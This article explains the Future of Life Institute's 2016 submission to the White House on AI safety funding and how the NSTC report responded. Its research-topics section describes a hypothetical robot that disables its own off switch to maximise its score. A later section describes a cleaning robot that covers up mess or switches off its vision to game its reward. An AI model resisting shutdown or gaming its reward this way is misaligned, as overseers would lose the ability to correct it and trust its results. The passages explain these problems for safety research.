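# The Future of Life Institute's 2016 submission to the White House on the future of AI

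## The White House request and the institute that answered it

In the summer of 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public how the United States should prepare for artificial intelligence. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a two-year-old nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, was among those that responded. In its submission, Respondent 149 in OSTP's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), FLI urged more spending on research to keep AI safe and asked that this research receive at least 5% of all AI funding. The administration set out its own conclusions on 12 October in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which favoured some research on the long-term risks of superintelligent machines but held that such concerns "should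 have little impact on current policy".

### AI and its vocabulary in 2016

AI programs in 2016 each did one kind of task, such as labelling photographs, playing strategic games or translating text usably but not fluently. The pace of improvement had surprised specialists. The National Science and Technology Council reported that the best program's error rate on a popular image-recognition test fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, compared with about 5% for people.

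Officials called these systems Narrow AI. They used the term General AI for a notional future system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. FLI used the word superintelligence for AI that exceeds most or all human mental capabilities. Value alignment means making an AI system's goals match what people actually want, which is difficult because people's instructions leave out much that they take for granted. Safety research aims to make AI systems robust, understandable, controllable and aligned, rather than more capable. For example, training a program to recognise more kinds of object adds capability, while getting it to notice when it faces something unfamiliar and act cautiously is safety research.

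### The request

Congress created OSTP in 1976 to advise the president on science and technology policy and budgets. Its director also manages the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which coordinates science policy across executive departments and agencies.

The consultation began on 3 May 2016, when Ed Felten, a deputy US chief technology officer at OSTP, announced four public workshops and a new NSTC Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in a post that appears in Robohub's *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* (2016). Felten described current AI as "confined to narrow, specific tasks", warned that AI systems can behave in surprising ways, and promised a public report later in the year. The subcommittee was to watch for technical milestones in government, in industry and abroad, coordinate federal activity, and get agencies using more AI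 in public services before the administration left office. Its brief was therefore at least as much about adoption as about caution. Felten chaired it with Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and twenty departments and agencies had seats, including the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the Social Security Administration.

The four workshops became five when OSTP added an event at a summit for entrepreneurs in California.

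| Date (2016) | Place | Subject | Co-hosts with OSTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Seattle | Law and governance | National Economic Council, University of Washington |
| 7 June | Washington, DC | AI for social good | Association for the Advancement of AI, Computing Community Consortium |
| 23 June | Palo Alto | Emerging topics and societal benefit | Stanford University |
| 28 June | Pittsburgh | Technology, safety and control | Carnegie Mellon University |
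| 7 July | New York | Social and economic impacts | National Economic Council, New York University |

More than 2,000 people attended in person, and over 3,500 watched the Washington workshop online. A day in Pittsburgh was devoted to safety. The New York organisers limited their workshop to the challenges of the next five to ten years.

The written part of the consultation was a request for information (RFI), a public notice in which a US agency invites comments. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) appeared on 27 June in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The first four of its eleven topics matched the workshops: law and governance, the public good, safety and control, and social and economic effects. In the next four, on research and training, OSTP asked about the most fundamental questions in the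 field, the most important research gaps, the training scientists would need, and how government, universities and philanthropies could encourage work across disciplines. It also asked which data sets would speed up AI development and whether prizes or advance purchase commitments could steer that development toward social needs. The last topic covered anything else worth considering. FLI argued for funding under the sixth topic, on research gaps, and the eighth, on what funders could do.

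Answers were voluntary and due by 22 July, less than four weeks after the request was published. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) would not consider answers over 2,000 words or pay for any, and it might post them online unchanged. It accepted no duty to act on them. The notice also left the purpose of the comments unclear. OSTP staff wrote that the workshops and the subcommittee's work "may feed into" a public report, but did not mention the written comments in that sentence. However, the notice directed the comments to Terah Lyons, an OSTP policy adviser who was also executive secretary of the subcommittee that wrote the report.

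Felten and Lyons (2016) released all 161 responses on 6 September. The report followed on 12 October with a companion on federally funded research, the "National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan" (the strategic plan).

### The respondents

The published file is a strange mixture. Respondent 1, Chris Nicholson of the software firm Skymind, sent several pages on how neural networks could detect failures in city infrastructure and what might reduce the harm from job losses. Respondent 2, a writer, sent one sentence in favour of both safety and development. Respondent 8 wrote only "Use Clarke's three laws!", presumably meaning Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Another citizen welcomed "our new arificial overlords", a self-described truck driver warned that AI research would automate his trade, and a correspondent at a theological seminary in Budapest sent a theory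 combining the Kabbalah, opera and inherited stress. The total of 161 overstates the number of people who wrote in, because one commenter is listed as Respondents 5, 6 and 7, and one student's comment appears twice, as 12 and 13.

The responses before and after FLI's in the file were more typical of the professional answers. Respondent 148, from the company Talla, wrote about AI tutors that poor families could reach by text message. Respondent 150, a researcher at the Air Force Institute of Technology, proposed a variant of the Turing test in which the computer asks the questions.

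Organised interests also responded, and they wanted different things. In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), dated the day of the deadline, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, pressed the government to prepare quickly for changes in work and education. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, used its own *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* to argue for patience and "permissionless innovation", roughly the freedom to try new technology without asking first. Wright (2016), in *The Future of AI*, reported that the Computing Community Consortium, which speaks for academic computing researchers and had co-hosted the Washington workshop, also responded. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which like FLI works on AI safety, sent a submission too, as its *White House submissions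 and report on AI safety* (2016) records. OSTP had not told respondents how it would weigh a research institute's argument against a company's, or serious responses against jokes.

### The Future of Life Institute before the request

Five people founded FLI in 2014: Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, statistician Viktoriya Krakovna, and Meia Chita-Tegmark of Boston University. Its stated mission was to support research and initiatives "for safeguarding life" and to develop optimistic visions of the future. The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015) describes it as a "volunteer-run research and outreach organization" working on existential risks, meaning dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

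Although AI was its main concern, the institute also held a conference on nuclear weapons at MIT in April 2016, where the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, announced that the city council had voted to divest its $1 billion pension fund from companies that make these weapons. The organisation was still small. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017), unpaid directors and volunteers did most of the management, and it spent $2.6 million that year, mostly on grants to AI researchers.

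FLI owed its standing in AI to a meeting in San Juan, Puerto Rico, on 2–5 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) describes the meeting, which about 80 people attended. The organising committee included the three founders of DeepMind, research directors from Google and Microsoft, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook. The organisers kept the press out so that participants could speak freely. Sessions covered jobs, law and the route to human-level AI. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, and Elon Musk, who ran SpaceX and Tesla, spoke at a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", named after the idea that machines able to design better machines might improve very fast.

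An open letter followed within days. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), as *AI Magazine* printed it that winter, the signatories recommended more research to make AI robust and beneficial, meaning that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". More than 70 researchers had signed by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time the magazine printed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, leading figures in the neural-network methods behind the field's recent progress. The letter does not mention superintelligence, and a researcher who thought General AI was centuries away could agree with every sentence. The signatures therefore show wide support for safety research in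 general, but are much weaker evidence of how many signatories worried about the long term.

A companion document, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), gave the details. It divided the near-term technical problems into verification, validity, security and control. Verification is proving that a system has certain formal properties, and validity is making sure that a system with those properties does nothing unwanted. Security is preventing manipulation by outsiders, and control is people's ability to correct a system once it is running.

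The difference between verification and validity matters most for value alignment. A proof about an AI system shows that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. A system with a perfect proof can still do harm, because φ may be false in the real world or ψ may be the wrong requirement. In an example Russell and colleagues took from Russell's textbook, engineers tell a robot vacuum cleaner that can empty its own container to pick up as much dirt as possible. The robot will dump the dirt, clean it up and dump it again, which meets the requirement exactly. The engineers should have specified a clean floor. No further proof can catch the mistake, since nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" against which to check ψ.

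The institute compared long-term safety research to home insurance. People insure their homes without believing that they will probably burn down, and the institute argued that a modest investment in safety research likewise needs only a non-negligible chance that AI will surpass people at most cognitive tasks. It thought few researchers would confidently call that chance negligible, given the record of such predictions. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived of the chain reaction. The insurance comparison is a good argument for spending something, but it doesn't establish how much, because the right amount depends on how likely the danger is and how much early research would reduce it.

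On 15 January 2015, CSER (2015) announced that Musk was giving $10 million for a research programme that FLI would run. Most of the money was for technical work, and the rest was for economics, law, ethics and policy. That July, FLI awarded about $7 million to 37 projects chosen from nearly 300 applicants (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Some teams studied how machines could learn human preferences by observing behaviour, while others studied how AI systems could explain their decisions or how people could keep meaningful control of weapons. The average award was about $190,000, for work lasting up to three years.

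FLI was already funding safety research when it asked the government to do so. It asked partly because its own money had run short in the first grant round. Musk's share of that round was capped at $6 million. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that followed the selection closely, concluded that promising proposals would fail for lack of funds and added $1,186,000. Even so, the organisers advised finalists that requests under $100,000 stood a better chance, and Open Philanthropy suspected that small budgets had helped drive away some strong applicants from leading institutions. It thought this might be part of why deep learning, the many-layered neural networks then transforming the field, was under-represented among the winners.

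The other reason was that, as Tegmark told a reporter in a story carried by Carrier Management (2015), "so far all the investments have been about making the systems more intelligent." Companies had every incentive to keep making those investments, and a charity with one large donor could not match them. The federal government could, since it had been the main funder of American AI research for most of the field's history. One possible drawback of involving it was that attention to AI risk might provoke counterproductive regulation. Open Philanthropy had weighed this in 2015 and expected work of this kind to make such regulation less likely on balance.

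Conn (2016) reported on the first two White House workshops for FLI's website in *The White House Considers the Future of AI*. She found many speakers, especially in Seattle, more concerned with the short term than with General AI. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, had signed FLI's open letter the year before, but he opened the Seattle meeting by arguing that there was ample time to deal with longer-term worries and that jobs and privacy should come first. Conn replied that many near-term problems, such as opaque decisions and unexpected behaviour, would also need solving for General AI. Her article appeared on 16 June, so FLI knew five weeks before the deadline that much of the expert advice reaching the White House treated long-term risks as secondary.

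## What the institute asked for, and why

FLI answered the request twice. In OSTP's published file, Richard Mallah of FLI is Respondent 95, and co-founder Anthony Aguirre is Respondent 149, with a text headed "revised version". The two answers share much of their wording, so Mallah's is almost certainly the earlier draft. The revision is more cautious about jobs and legal rights for machines, but it is bolder in discussing superintelligence, which Mallah's does not discuss.

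### The safety argument

FLI expected that in the short term AI would be a tool that people and organisations use for their own ends, which might include curing most diseases and developing clean energy. Later, AI systems might become agents that work out for themselves how to reach the goals people give them. FLI wrote that researchers had "rightly" concentrated so far on making AI more capable, but that they now also needed to learn how to make it serve good aims reliably.

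An ordinary program carries out steps that a programmer wrote down, whereas an AI system works out for itself how to reach its goal. This makes AI systems useful, because they may find methods that nobody had thought of, but it also creates the difficulty, because they may find methods that nobody would have allowed.

People are also bad at stating goals. They rely on shared, unspoken knowledge when they talk about what they value, so a formal statement of those values will probably omit much that matters. FLI illustrated this with old stories, including that of King Midas, who asks that everything he touches turn to gold and finds that his food does too. He didn't think to exclude food because people would take it for granted that he still wanted to eat. FLI used Nick Bostrom's term "perverse instantiation" for an outcome that meets a goal as stated but defeats its purpose.

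Stuart Russell, whom FLI cited on this point, had expressed it mathematically in a passage that MIRI quoted in its own response to OSTP. Suppose that *n* variables describe a situation and a system's objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* < *n*. The system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, because even a tiny gain in the objective outweighs any change in something that doesn't count towards it. For example, a program that schedules a factory solely to maximise output will run loud machines all night for an extra 0.1%, even if the noise keeps the neighbours awake.

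FLI doubted that adding the missing rules would solve the problem, since people cannot reliably identify what they have overlooked. Mallah wrote in his draft that adding a fourth and fifth law to Asimov's three would only delay the trouble, because the system would look for the next easiest way to reach its goal.

People could still catch mistakes by watching what a system does, but FLI expected this oversight to weaken. Some systems would become too complex to understand, and pressure for efficiency would lead people to rely on them and give them control anyway. In a response that MIRI excerpted, the Association for the Advancement of AI, the field's main scientific society, said that financial traders were already in an "arms race" to make decisions as fast as possible, and that AI can decide faster than people can monitor.

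FLI concluded that the importance of safety grows in proportion to the power and generality of AI systems. In the short term, safety matters as it does for any widely used technology. But if AI became superintelligent, its abilities might quickly exceed those of people, and safety and value alignment would become "questions of existential importance".

FLI gave neither a date nor a probability for superintelligence. In its own response, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford cited a survey in which most AI experts expected machines to match a typical person in most professions before 2050. Leaving out a date made FLI's argument harder to dismiss, but it also left unclear why the research had to start in 2016. MIRI's answer was that nobody knows when the breakthroughs will come and that useful work is already possible. It gave the example of probability theory, which mathematicians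 developed long before modern machine learning and which now provides many of its guarantees.

Some respondents thought that fears of uncontrollable AI rested on a confusion. Respondent 87 argued that a robot always stays within the limits of its program and hardware, so a Roomba may take an unpredictable path around a room but will not climb the walls. This is true but doesn't answer FLI, because the vacuum cleaner in Russell's textbook example, which dumps its dirt in order to collect it again, also stays within its limits. Such limits protect people only if everything the machine can do within them is acceptable, which becomes harder to ensure as designers let machines do more kinds of things. The US Chamber of Commerce, in another response that MIRI excerpted, attributed fears of rogue AI to the idea that machines might become sentient, but FLI's argument does not depend on sentience.

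### The funding argument

FLI thought that capability research could largely pay for itself. It wrote that AI had entered a "virtuous cycle", in which research leads to valuable products, whose value encourages more research. Russell and colleagues had used the same phrase and observed that even small improvements in performance were now worth large sums. FLI worried that this cycle leaves out research on safety, ethics and policy, which can have a "compelling public interest" and still fall outside what companies, and even many academic groups, choose to study. Economists make a similar case for public funding of basic science, which benefits everybody but returns little to whoever funds it.

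The argument is stronger for some kinds of safety research than for others. A company whose robots break things will lose customers, so it has its own reasons to pay for reliability. Google and its sister company X told OSTP that they favoured engineering research on safety problems. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, went further, saying private efforts such as OpenAI, then a new nonprofit laboratory, were already "ahead of the curve" on the more serious implications of advanced AI. But companies had little commercial reason to learn how to control a machine more intelligent than its makers, because no product on sale in 2016 depended on it.

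OpenAI told OSTP that researchers who studied the security of machine-learning systems had trouble getting funding and publishing their work, for reasons unrelated to profit. Machine-learning funders and publications regarded the work as security research, while those in security regarded it as machine learning.

### The eighteen research topics

FLI asked for more money for the work described in three research agendas: the one by Russell and colleagues, one from MIRI, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a new paper by researchers at Google and elsewhere. It listed 18 topics that these agendas address, in alphabetical order and without definitions. Few officials can have known what "concept geometry" or "computational sympathy" meant. The topics fall roughly into four groups, although it is unclear where the more obscure ones belong.

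| Purpose | Topics |
|---|---|
| Learning what people want | Ambiguity identification; computational sympathy; user modeling; values modeling |
| Keeping AI systems under control | Abstract reasoning about superior agents; computational humility or non-self-centered world models; computational respect or safe exploration; corrigibility or scalable control |
| Understanding what a system has learned | Anomaly explanation; concept geometry; feature identification; interpretability; ontology identification, refactoring and alignment |
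| Making learning and reasoning dependable | Formal verification; logical uncertainty modeling; metareasoning; robust induction; security in learning source provenance |

**Corrigibility** means that a system does not resist when people correct it or switch it off. Russell and colleagues explained why this needs research. Suppose a robot scores 1 for delivering a parcel and 0 for failing, and somebody will switch it off on the way with probability *p*. If nothing else can go wrong, its expected score is 1 − *p* if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch. A robot that simply maximises its score will therefore disable the switch, even if it has no fear of death. But if it is rewarded for being switched off, it may try to cause the shutdown. MIRI described the aim as an objective that gives a system no incentive to cause or prevent its own shutdown.

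**Interpretability.** Engineers need to know how a system reached its result. This is hard with neural networks because they store what they learn as a very large set of numbers that mean little to people. With better methods, an engineer might discover that a program for finding tumours was responding to a hospital's label in the corner of the scan. Such a program could do well in tests at that hospital and fail everywhere else.

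**Formal verification.** Researchers had already proved that seL4, the core program of an operating system, meets its specification. According to Russell and colleagues, AI is harder to verify, partly because ordinary software runs on a known machine, while a robot acts in a world its designers only partly know. Learning adds to the difficulty. The theoretical guarantees for learning systems are statistical: with probability at least 1 − δ, the system's error will be no greater than ε. These guarantees mostly assume simplified conditions, such as training examples drawn independently from the same source as the cases the system will later handle. Even then, making ε and δ small enough to be useful can take an impractical amount of data.

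Some AI systems learn by trial and error, which is dangerous when an error could send a car off a mountain road. Researchers working on safe exploration want these systems to learn about their surroundings without high-risk experiments.

**Logical uncertainty.** Standard probability theory covers uncertainty about facts, such as tomorrow's weather, but assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows logically from its beliefs. Real computers don't have time to work all of that out. For example, if you haven't calculated the trillionth digit of pi, it seems sensible to give each of the ten possible digits a probability of one tenth, even though only one is logically possible. MIRI wanted a theory of how to reason under this kind of uncertainty, because advanced systems would have to predict the results of computations that take too long to run. Of the five topics described here,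 this one is the furthest from anything a company would have paid for in 2016.

The institute later made a more usable guide to the field, the *FLI AI Safety Research Landscape*. This interactive map combines many research agendas, defines the topics and shows how they are connected.

### The 5% request

FLI's most specific request was that funders devote a "minimum of 5% of total assessed AI funding" to robustness, interpretability, value alignment and safety. It justified this by comparing AI with biotechnology and nuclear power, where safety is a major part of research. The comparison supports giving safety a substantial share, and 5% seems a reasonable starting point, but FLI did not say what share those fields spend on safety or how it arrived at its figure.

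It is also unclear whose funding FLI meant. The sentence before the request is about "federal and philanthropic research funding", which suggests that companies were not included. But "total" suggests a wider base, and FLI did not say who would do the assessing. The difference is large:

- **Federal spending alone.** The government's preliminary estimate for unclassified research on AI-related technologies in 2016 was about $1.2 billion, and 5% of that is $60 million a year. Classified research would add an unknown amount.
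- **Federal spending plus investment in startups.** Engine, a group that works with technology startups, gave OSTP a forecast that investment in AI startups would also reach $1.2 billion in 2016. Adding it would raise the minimum to $120 million, with the laboratories of the large technology companies still left out.

Even the lower figure, $60 million a year, was large for such a small field, at six times Musk's entire 2015 gift. At the average size of FLI's 2015 awards, $60 million would have paid for more than 300 projects, and FLI had received fewer than 300 applications in total. Funders might have struggled to spend that much well in the first year, but a dependable source of money would probably have drawn in more researchers.

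Unlike a fixed sum, a percentage would make safety funding rise automatically with AI funding, and FLI said it wanted the two to keep pace. However, a funder that gave exactly 5% would still spend $19 on other AI research for every dollar spent on safety. The categories were also loose. Robustness and interpretability are useful in almost any product, so an agency could have got much of the way to 5% by relabelling work it already paid for.

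### The other requests

FLI believed that technical research might be wasted if developers were too rushed to use it. Scientists who fear losing a race to build very powerful AI have more reason to cut corners on safety. The institute therefore recommended policies that encourage developers to cooperate, perhaps across companies and countries. It did not describe any such policy in detail.

FLI's main request on employment was for more research. It was persuaded by economists and others who thought that AI might replace people in a large fraction of jobs faster than new jobs appeared or workers retrained. It thought that in the longer term many people might have no skills of significant economic value, though it called this possibility "very contentious". Mallah's draft had gone further and asked the government to set up economic remedies in advance, starting at or near zero and increasing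 as needed.

FLI also wanted the people who build and deploy AI to understand ethics and formal risk analysis, or to work with people who do. It wanted them to be able to identify the values of the people a system affects and to think methodically about the worst that could happen when it is used.

The institute called discussion of legal rights for machines premature and urged "extreme caution" about setting precedents. Officials in Europe had recently drafted a plan to treat some robots as "electronic persons". The earlier draft of the submission had opposed such rights outright, on the grounds that they would empower whoever was behind the machine and displace people's rights.

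FLI asked the United States to support international agreements that keep a person involved in the decision to use force. Autonomous weapons might be cheap, hard to trace and usable from a distance at little risk, and FLI feared an arms race that would put a new type of weapon of mass destruction within reach of many groups and governments. It accepted that such agreements would be harder to enforce than those on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but thought they could still prevent or slow the race. DeepMind, the Google-owned AI company, also told OSTP that it supported a treaty ban.

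Apart from the weapons agreements, FLI asked for money, research, training and cooperation, none of which would have restricted what companies could build. It did not propose licensing or general regulation of AI, though other respondents did. Kentaro Toyama, a professor at the University of Michigan, wanted the government to license and oversee the riskier kinds of computer system, and Boeing suggested that AI should need a licence, as a human driver does.

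MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and OpenAI supported parts of this programme. All three wanted research on aligning AI with human intentions, and all but MIRI explicitly asked for public money for it, but none proposed a fixed share. MIRI also recommended cooperation to discourage races, in nearly the same words as FLI, so the two answers were probably not written independently. FLI did not address regulation, but MIRI advised against broad intervention, and the Future of Humanity Institute called regulation based on long-term concerns "extremely premature". OpenAI shared FLI's concern about jobs and expected AI eventually to make most people permanently unemployable. But it also warned that other countries could "out-smart" the United States if they took the lead in AI, and FLI thought this kind of fear would make developers careless.

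## How the White House report answered

The NSTC gave superintelligence about one page of the report. Its argument for leaving current policy alone does not assume that superintelligence is impossible, and much of the argument would hold even if FLI's fears were correct.

### The case for "little impact"

The NSTC's Committee on Technology, which reviewed the report, agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that General AI was at least decades away. Narrow AI programs used separate methods for separate problems, and many decades of attempts to extend them into General AI had made little progress. Experts had also been too optimistic before. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of the field, predicted in 1957 that computers would outplay people at chess within ten years, but it took forty. The NSTC warned readers not to extrapolate from a program's mastery of one task to a machine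 with much broader abilities.

In the covering letter, OSTP director John Holdren and chief technology officer Megan Smith went further and called General AI "very unlikely" within 20 years. The evidence in the report doesn't support that much confidence. In a survey it cited, half of the AI researchers thought General AI at least 50% likely by 2040, 24 years away. It also cited a review of technology forecasts, which found that those looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin-flips. That is a reason to distrust confident predictions that General AI is far off, as well as predictions that it is near. The companion volume, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), said that most AI researchers thought General AI was decades away, but that there was "no general consensus".

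The committee accepted that machines able to design better machines might, in principle, far surpass people. In the worst case, people would lose control of their future or die out. But the committee thought such an intelligence explosion was far from certain and perhaps impossible. Machine intelligence might instead keep growing gradually after passing the human level, which would presumably give people more time to adjust.

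The committee's most important claim was that the right policies for the near to medium term are "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears are justified. If so, officials can choose policies without knowing how likely the danger is, because a policy that is best in both cases has the highest expected value whether the probability of danger is 1% or 50%.

However, "almost" leaves room for exceptions, such as safety research. Research on controlling a superintelligent machine is worth much more if such a machine is coming, so the right amount to spend on it does depend on *p*. The committee allowed for this by favouring investment in research on "longer-term capabilities and how their challenges might be managed", but it did not say how much to invest.

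The White House report said that the best way to prepare for extreme risks was to work on milder ones already present, such as failures of security, privacy and safety. One of its examples was a photo-captioning program that had labeled some close-ups of dark-skinned faces "gorilla", although it had done well in tests on photographs in general. Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, told the Pittsburgh workshop that the most effective precaution available was to make a long list of possible bad outcomes and write special tests for each. Engineers who get used to working this way will probably handle more powerful systems better too. But the method catches only failures that somebody has thought to list, and FLI was most worried about failures that nobody would anticipate.

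Officials also had near-term benefits to protect. They expected that self-driving vehicles might save hundreds of thousands of lives a year worldwide, and rules designed for a machine that might be decades away could have delayed those vehicles.

The committee first wrote that long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy", but at the end of the passage it wrote only that they "should not be the main driver" of policy. This weaker conclusion is much easier to defend. FLI could have accepted it, since most of its requests would have made sense even without superintelligence.

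### The sceptics and the president

Several respondents had given OSTP similar advice, and MIRI published excerpts from four of them. The Association for the Advancement of AI (AAAI) wrote that most AI researchers doubted the prospects of superintelligent AI, and that "false perceptions of threat" should not lead anyone to curtail research. The Association for Computing Machinery's AI group complained that the media featured the opinions of "celebrity non-experts". It thought superintelligence was decades away and might never come. It warned that exaggerated beliefs about AI could lead people to use systems carelessly in situations the systems could not handle, and that the resulting disappointment could set back research. The US Chamber of Commerce thought fears of rogue AI rested on a misunderstanding and wanted scrutiny of the people who might misuse AI through error or malice.

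The Niskanen Center wrote that officials should not discuss AI in alarming terms without any quantifiable risk. In support, it quoted FLI's statement that civilisation will flourish if wisdom keeps ahead of the growing power of technology, and that the way to achieve this with AI is to support safety research rather than to hold the technology back. Niskanen was right that FLI did not want to slow AI down. But Niskanen advised the government to promote consumer education and work with developers, and left out the safety research that FLI recommended.

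The full file that OSTP released includes other sceptics. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, asked OSTP to help dispel "alarmist myths", including the claims that AI would raise unemployment or wipe out humanity. The American Action Forum, another think tank, doubted that human-like AI would ever exist. Even so, the first danger it listed was FLI's central technical worry, that an incorrectly specified objective could lead to side effects or cheating by the AI. The AAAI also called research on safer AI methods urgent. Doubts about superintelligence were therefore compatible with much of the research FLI wanted, and the sceptics mostly argued against restrictions that FLI had not proposed.

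President Obama took a similar view in an interview with *Wired* magazine published at about the same time as the report. He said most people were not worrying about the singularity, another name for an intelligence explosion. He thought they were asking, "is my job going to be replaced by a machine?", according to Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI*. In the passages that MIRI quoted, he called General AI "a reasonably long way away" and said he had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats. But he saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show General AI approaching. If General AI took three to five decades, he said, later generations could "see it coming and figure it out".

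### Watching for General AI

Obama's reasoning depends on getting a warning in time, and the NSTC proposed a way to look for one. Three of the report's 23 recommendations would have had the government watch for milestones on the way to General AI, though none of the 23 mentions it by name. FLI had not requested any of the three. Recommendation 10 asked the NSTC's AI subcommittee to keep a list of milestones and report regularly to senior officials. Recommendation 11 asked the government to watch for milestones in other countries too, and Recommendation 12 asked companies to tell the government when they were likely to reach one soon.

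Researchers at the workshops disagreed about what the milestones should be. Some expected single systems to take on broader and less structured tasks, so one milestone would be a robot that does all routine housework as well as a person. Others would look for one method that could do what had previously required several. The technical challenge researchers mentioned most often was transfer learning, in which a program applies what it learned from one task to another. For example, a model trained to translate English into Spanish might learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian, much faster than it otherwise would.

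The NSTC also suggested surveying experts repeatedly, to see whether their forecasts were changing, and running prediction markets, in which people profit from being right. These were sensible ideas, since a government that intends to wait especially needs to know when waiting has become dangerous. But the report did not say what anyone should do once a milestone had passed. The plan also relied on commercial laboratories being open about their work. The NSTC noted that they regularly published their findings, and warned that monitoring would become harder if competition made them more secretive. Recommendation 12 relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily, and they would have most reason to refuse when competition was making them secretive.

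### FLI's requests and what came of them

| FLI's request | The government's answer |
|---|---|
| More research on safety and value alignment | Supported in general terms; Recommendation 19 asks professionals to develop "AI safety engineering" |
| At least 5% of AI funding for safety | No minimum share; Recommendation 13 favours basic and long-term AI research |
| Cooperation to discourage races | Recommendations 20 and 21 favour international engagement and joint research, without mentioning races |
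| Research on AI and jobs | Recommendation 15 promises a further report by the end of 2016 |
| Training in ethics and risk analysis | Recommendation 18 asks schools and universities to teach ethics, security, privacy and safety |
| International agreements on autonomous weapons | Recommendation 23 calls for a single US policy |
| Caution about legal rights for machines | No mention |

**Safety research.** The report explained the technical problem well, mainly by quoting a long passage from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", one of the three research agendas that FLI had recommended. The paper's running example is a robot that cleans houses, and it describes five ways in which the robot could go wrong:

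- It might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision or cover the mess up.
- It should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a stray phone, and its owners don't have time to answer a question about every object.
- While trying out ways to mop, it might put a wet mop into an electrical socket.
- Habits it learned on a factory floor might be dangerous in an office.

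The NSTC summed up the overall problem as how to give machines common sense. This description fits the wet mop example, because a robot that understood electricity would presumably avoid the socket. It fits the example of the robot that covers up mess less well, because that robot may understand what its owners want but is rewarded for something else. Making it more intelligent would help it find better ways to cheat, which was FLI's point about badly stated goals.

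The NSTC wrote that a system "cannot and should not be deployed" if practitioners cannot be justifiably confident that it is safe and controllable. It also observed that engineering fields tend to begin as a craft and become more rigorous as they mature, and that AI developers could learn from people who build aircraft, bridges and power plants. Recommendation 19, which followed from this, was mild. It asked AI professionals, safety professionals and their societies to work towards a mature field of AI safety engineering, but gave the government no task and offered no money.

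The NSTC argued strongly for spending more on AI. It cited estimates that overall research spending was only a quarter to a half of the level that would be best for economic growth. Research agencies had told it that AI researchers could make good use of a significant increase. The NSTC made the same point as FLI about underinvestment by companies, but used it to support basic AI research as a whole rather than safety research. Jason Furman, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, had said in July that his biggest worry about AI was "that we do not have enough of [it]".

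Recommendation 13 was that the government should "prioritize basic and long-term AI research". Here "long-term" refers to research that takes many years to produce results, not to research on long-term safety. The strategic plan makes this clear, because its chapter on long-term investment includes a section on pursuing General AI. An agency could have followed the recommendation by funding work that brought General AI closer, without spending anything on making it safe. FLI's 5% rule would have required spending on safety, but neither the report nor the strategic plan set a share of any size.

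**Cooperation.** Recommendation 20 called for a government-wide strategy on international engagement, and Recommendation 21 for exchanging information and collaborating on research with other governments, companies and universities. Such contacts might have built trust, but the NSTC did not discuss the danger of developers racing to build very powerful systems, which FLI had wanted policies to prevent. The strategic plan presented international competition mainly as a reason to invest. It noted that the United States no longer led the world in the number of articles on deep learning, and said the country had to concentrate on long-term research to "maintain a world leadership position".

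On jobs, the government did most of what FLI asked. The report predicted that AI could eliminate some jobs or lower wages, especially for low- and medium-skill work, and that the government would probably need to step in so that everyone shared the benefits. It left the details to a further study, which would also recommend policies. The report did not address FLI's longer-term worry about people without marketable skills.

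The NSTC agreed that ethics should be part of an education in AI, and added that people also need the technical skill to carry out good intentions. But Recommendation 18 covers only teaching in schools and universities. FLI had also wanted organisations that use AI to study what their systems might do in the worst case.

The two positions were furthest apart on weapons. The US government's priority was that all weapons, autonomous or not, comply with international humanitarian law, which requires armed forces to distinguish combatants from civilians and to avoid excessive harm to civilians. This standard may allow a weapon that chooses its own targets, whereas FLI wanted a person involved. A 2012 Defense Department directive required senior officials to approve lethal weapons of this kind before development and again before use, but did not forbid them. The NSTC remarked that "meaningful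 human control", the phrase other countries were using in talks on the subject, had no definition. It favoured steps to control proliferation but did not discuss the arms race that FLI feared.

**Machine rights.** FLI had asked only that the government avoid setting precedents, so the silence probably suited it.

The NSTC reported a general consensus among respondents against broad regulation of AI research or practice, and FLI had not asked for any.

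### Safety in the strategic plan

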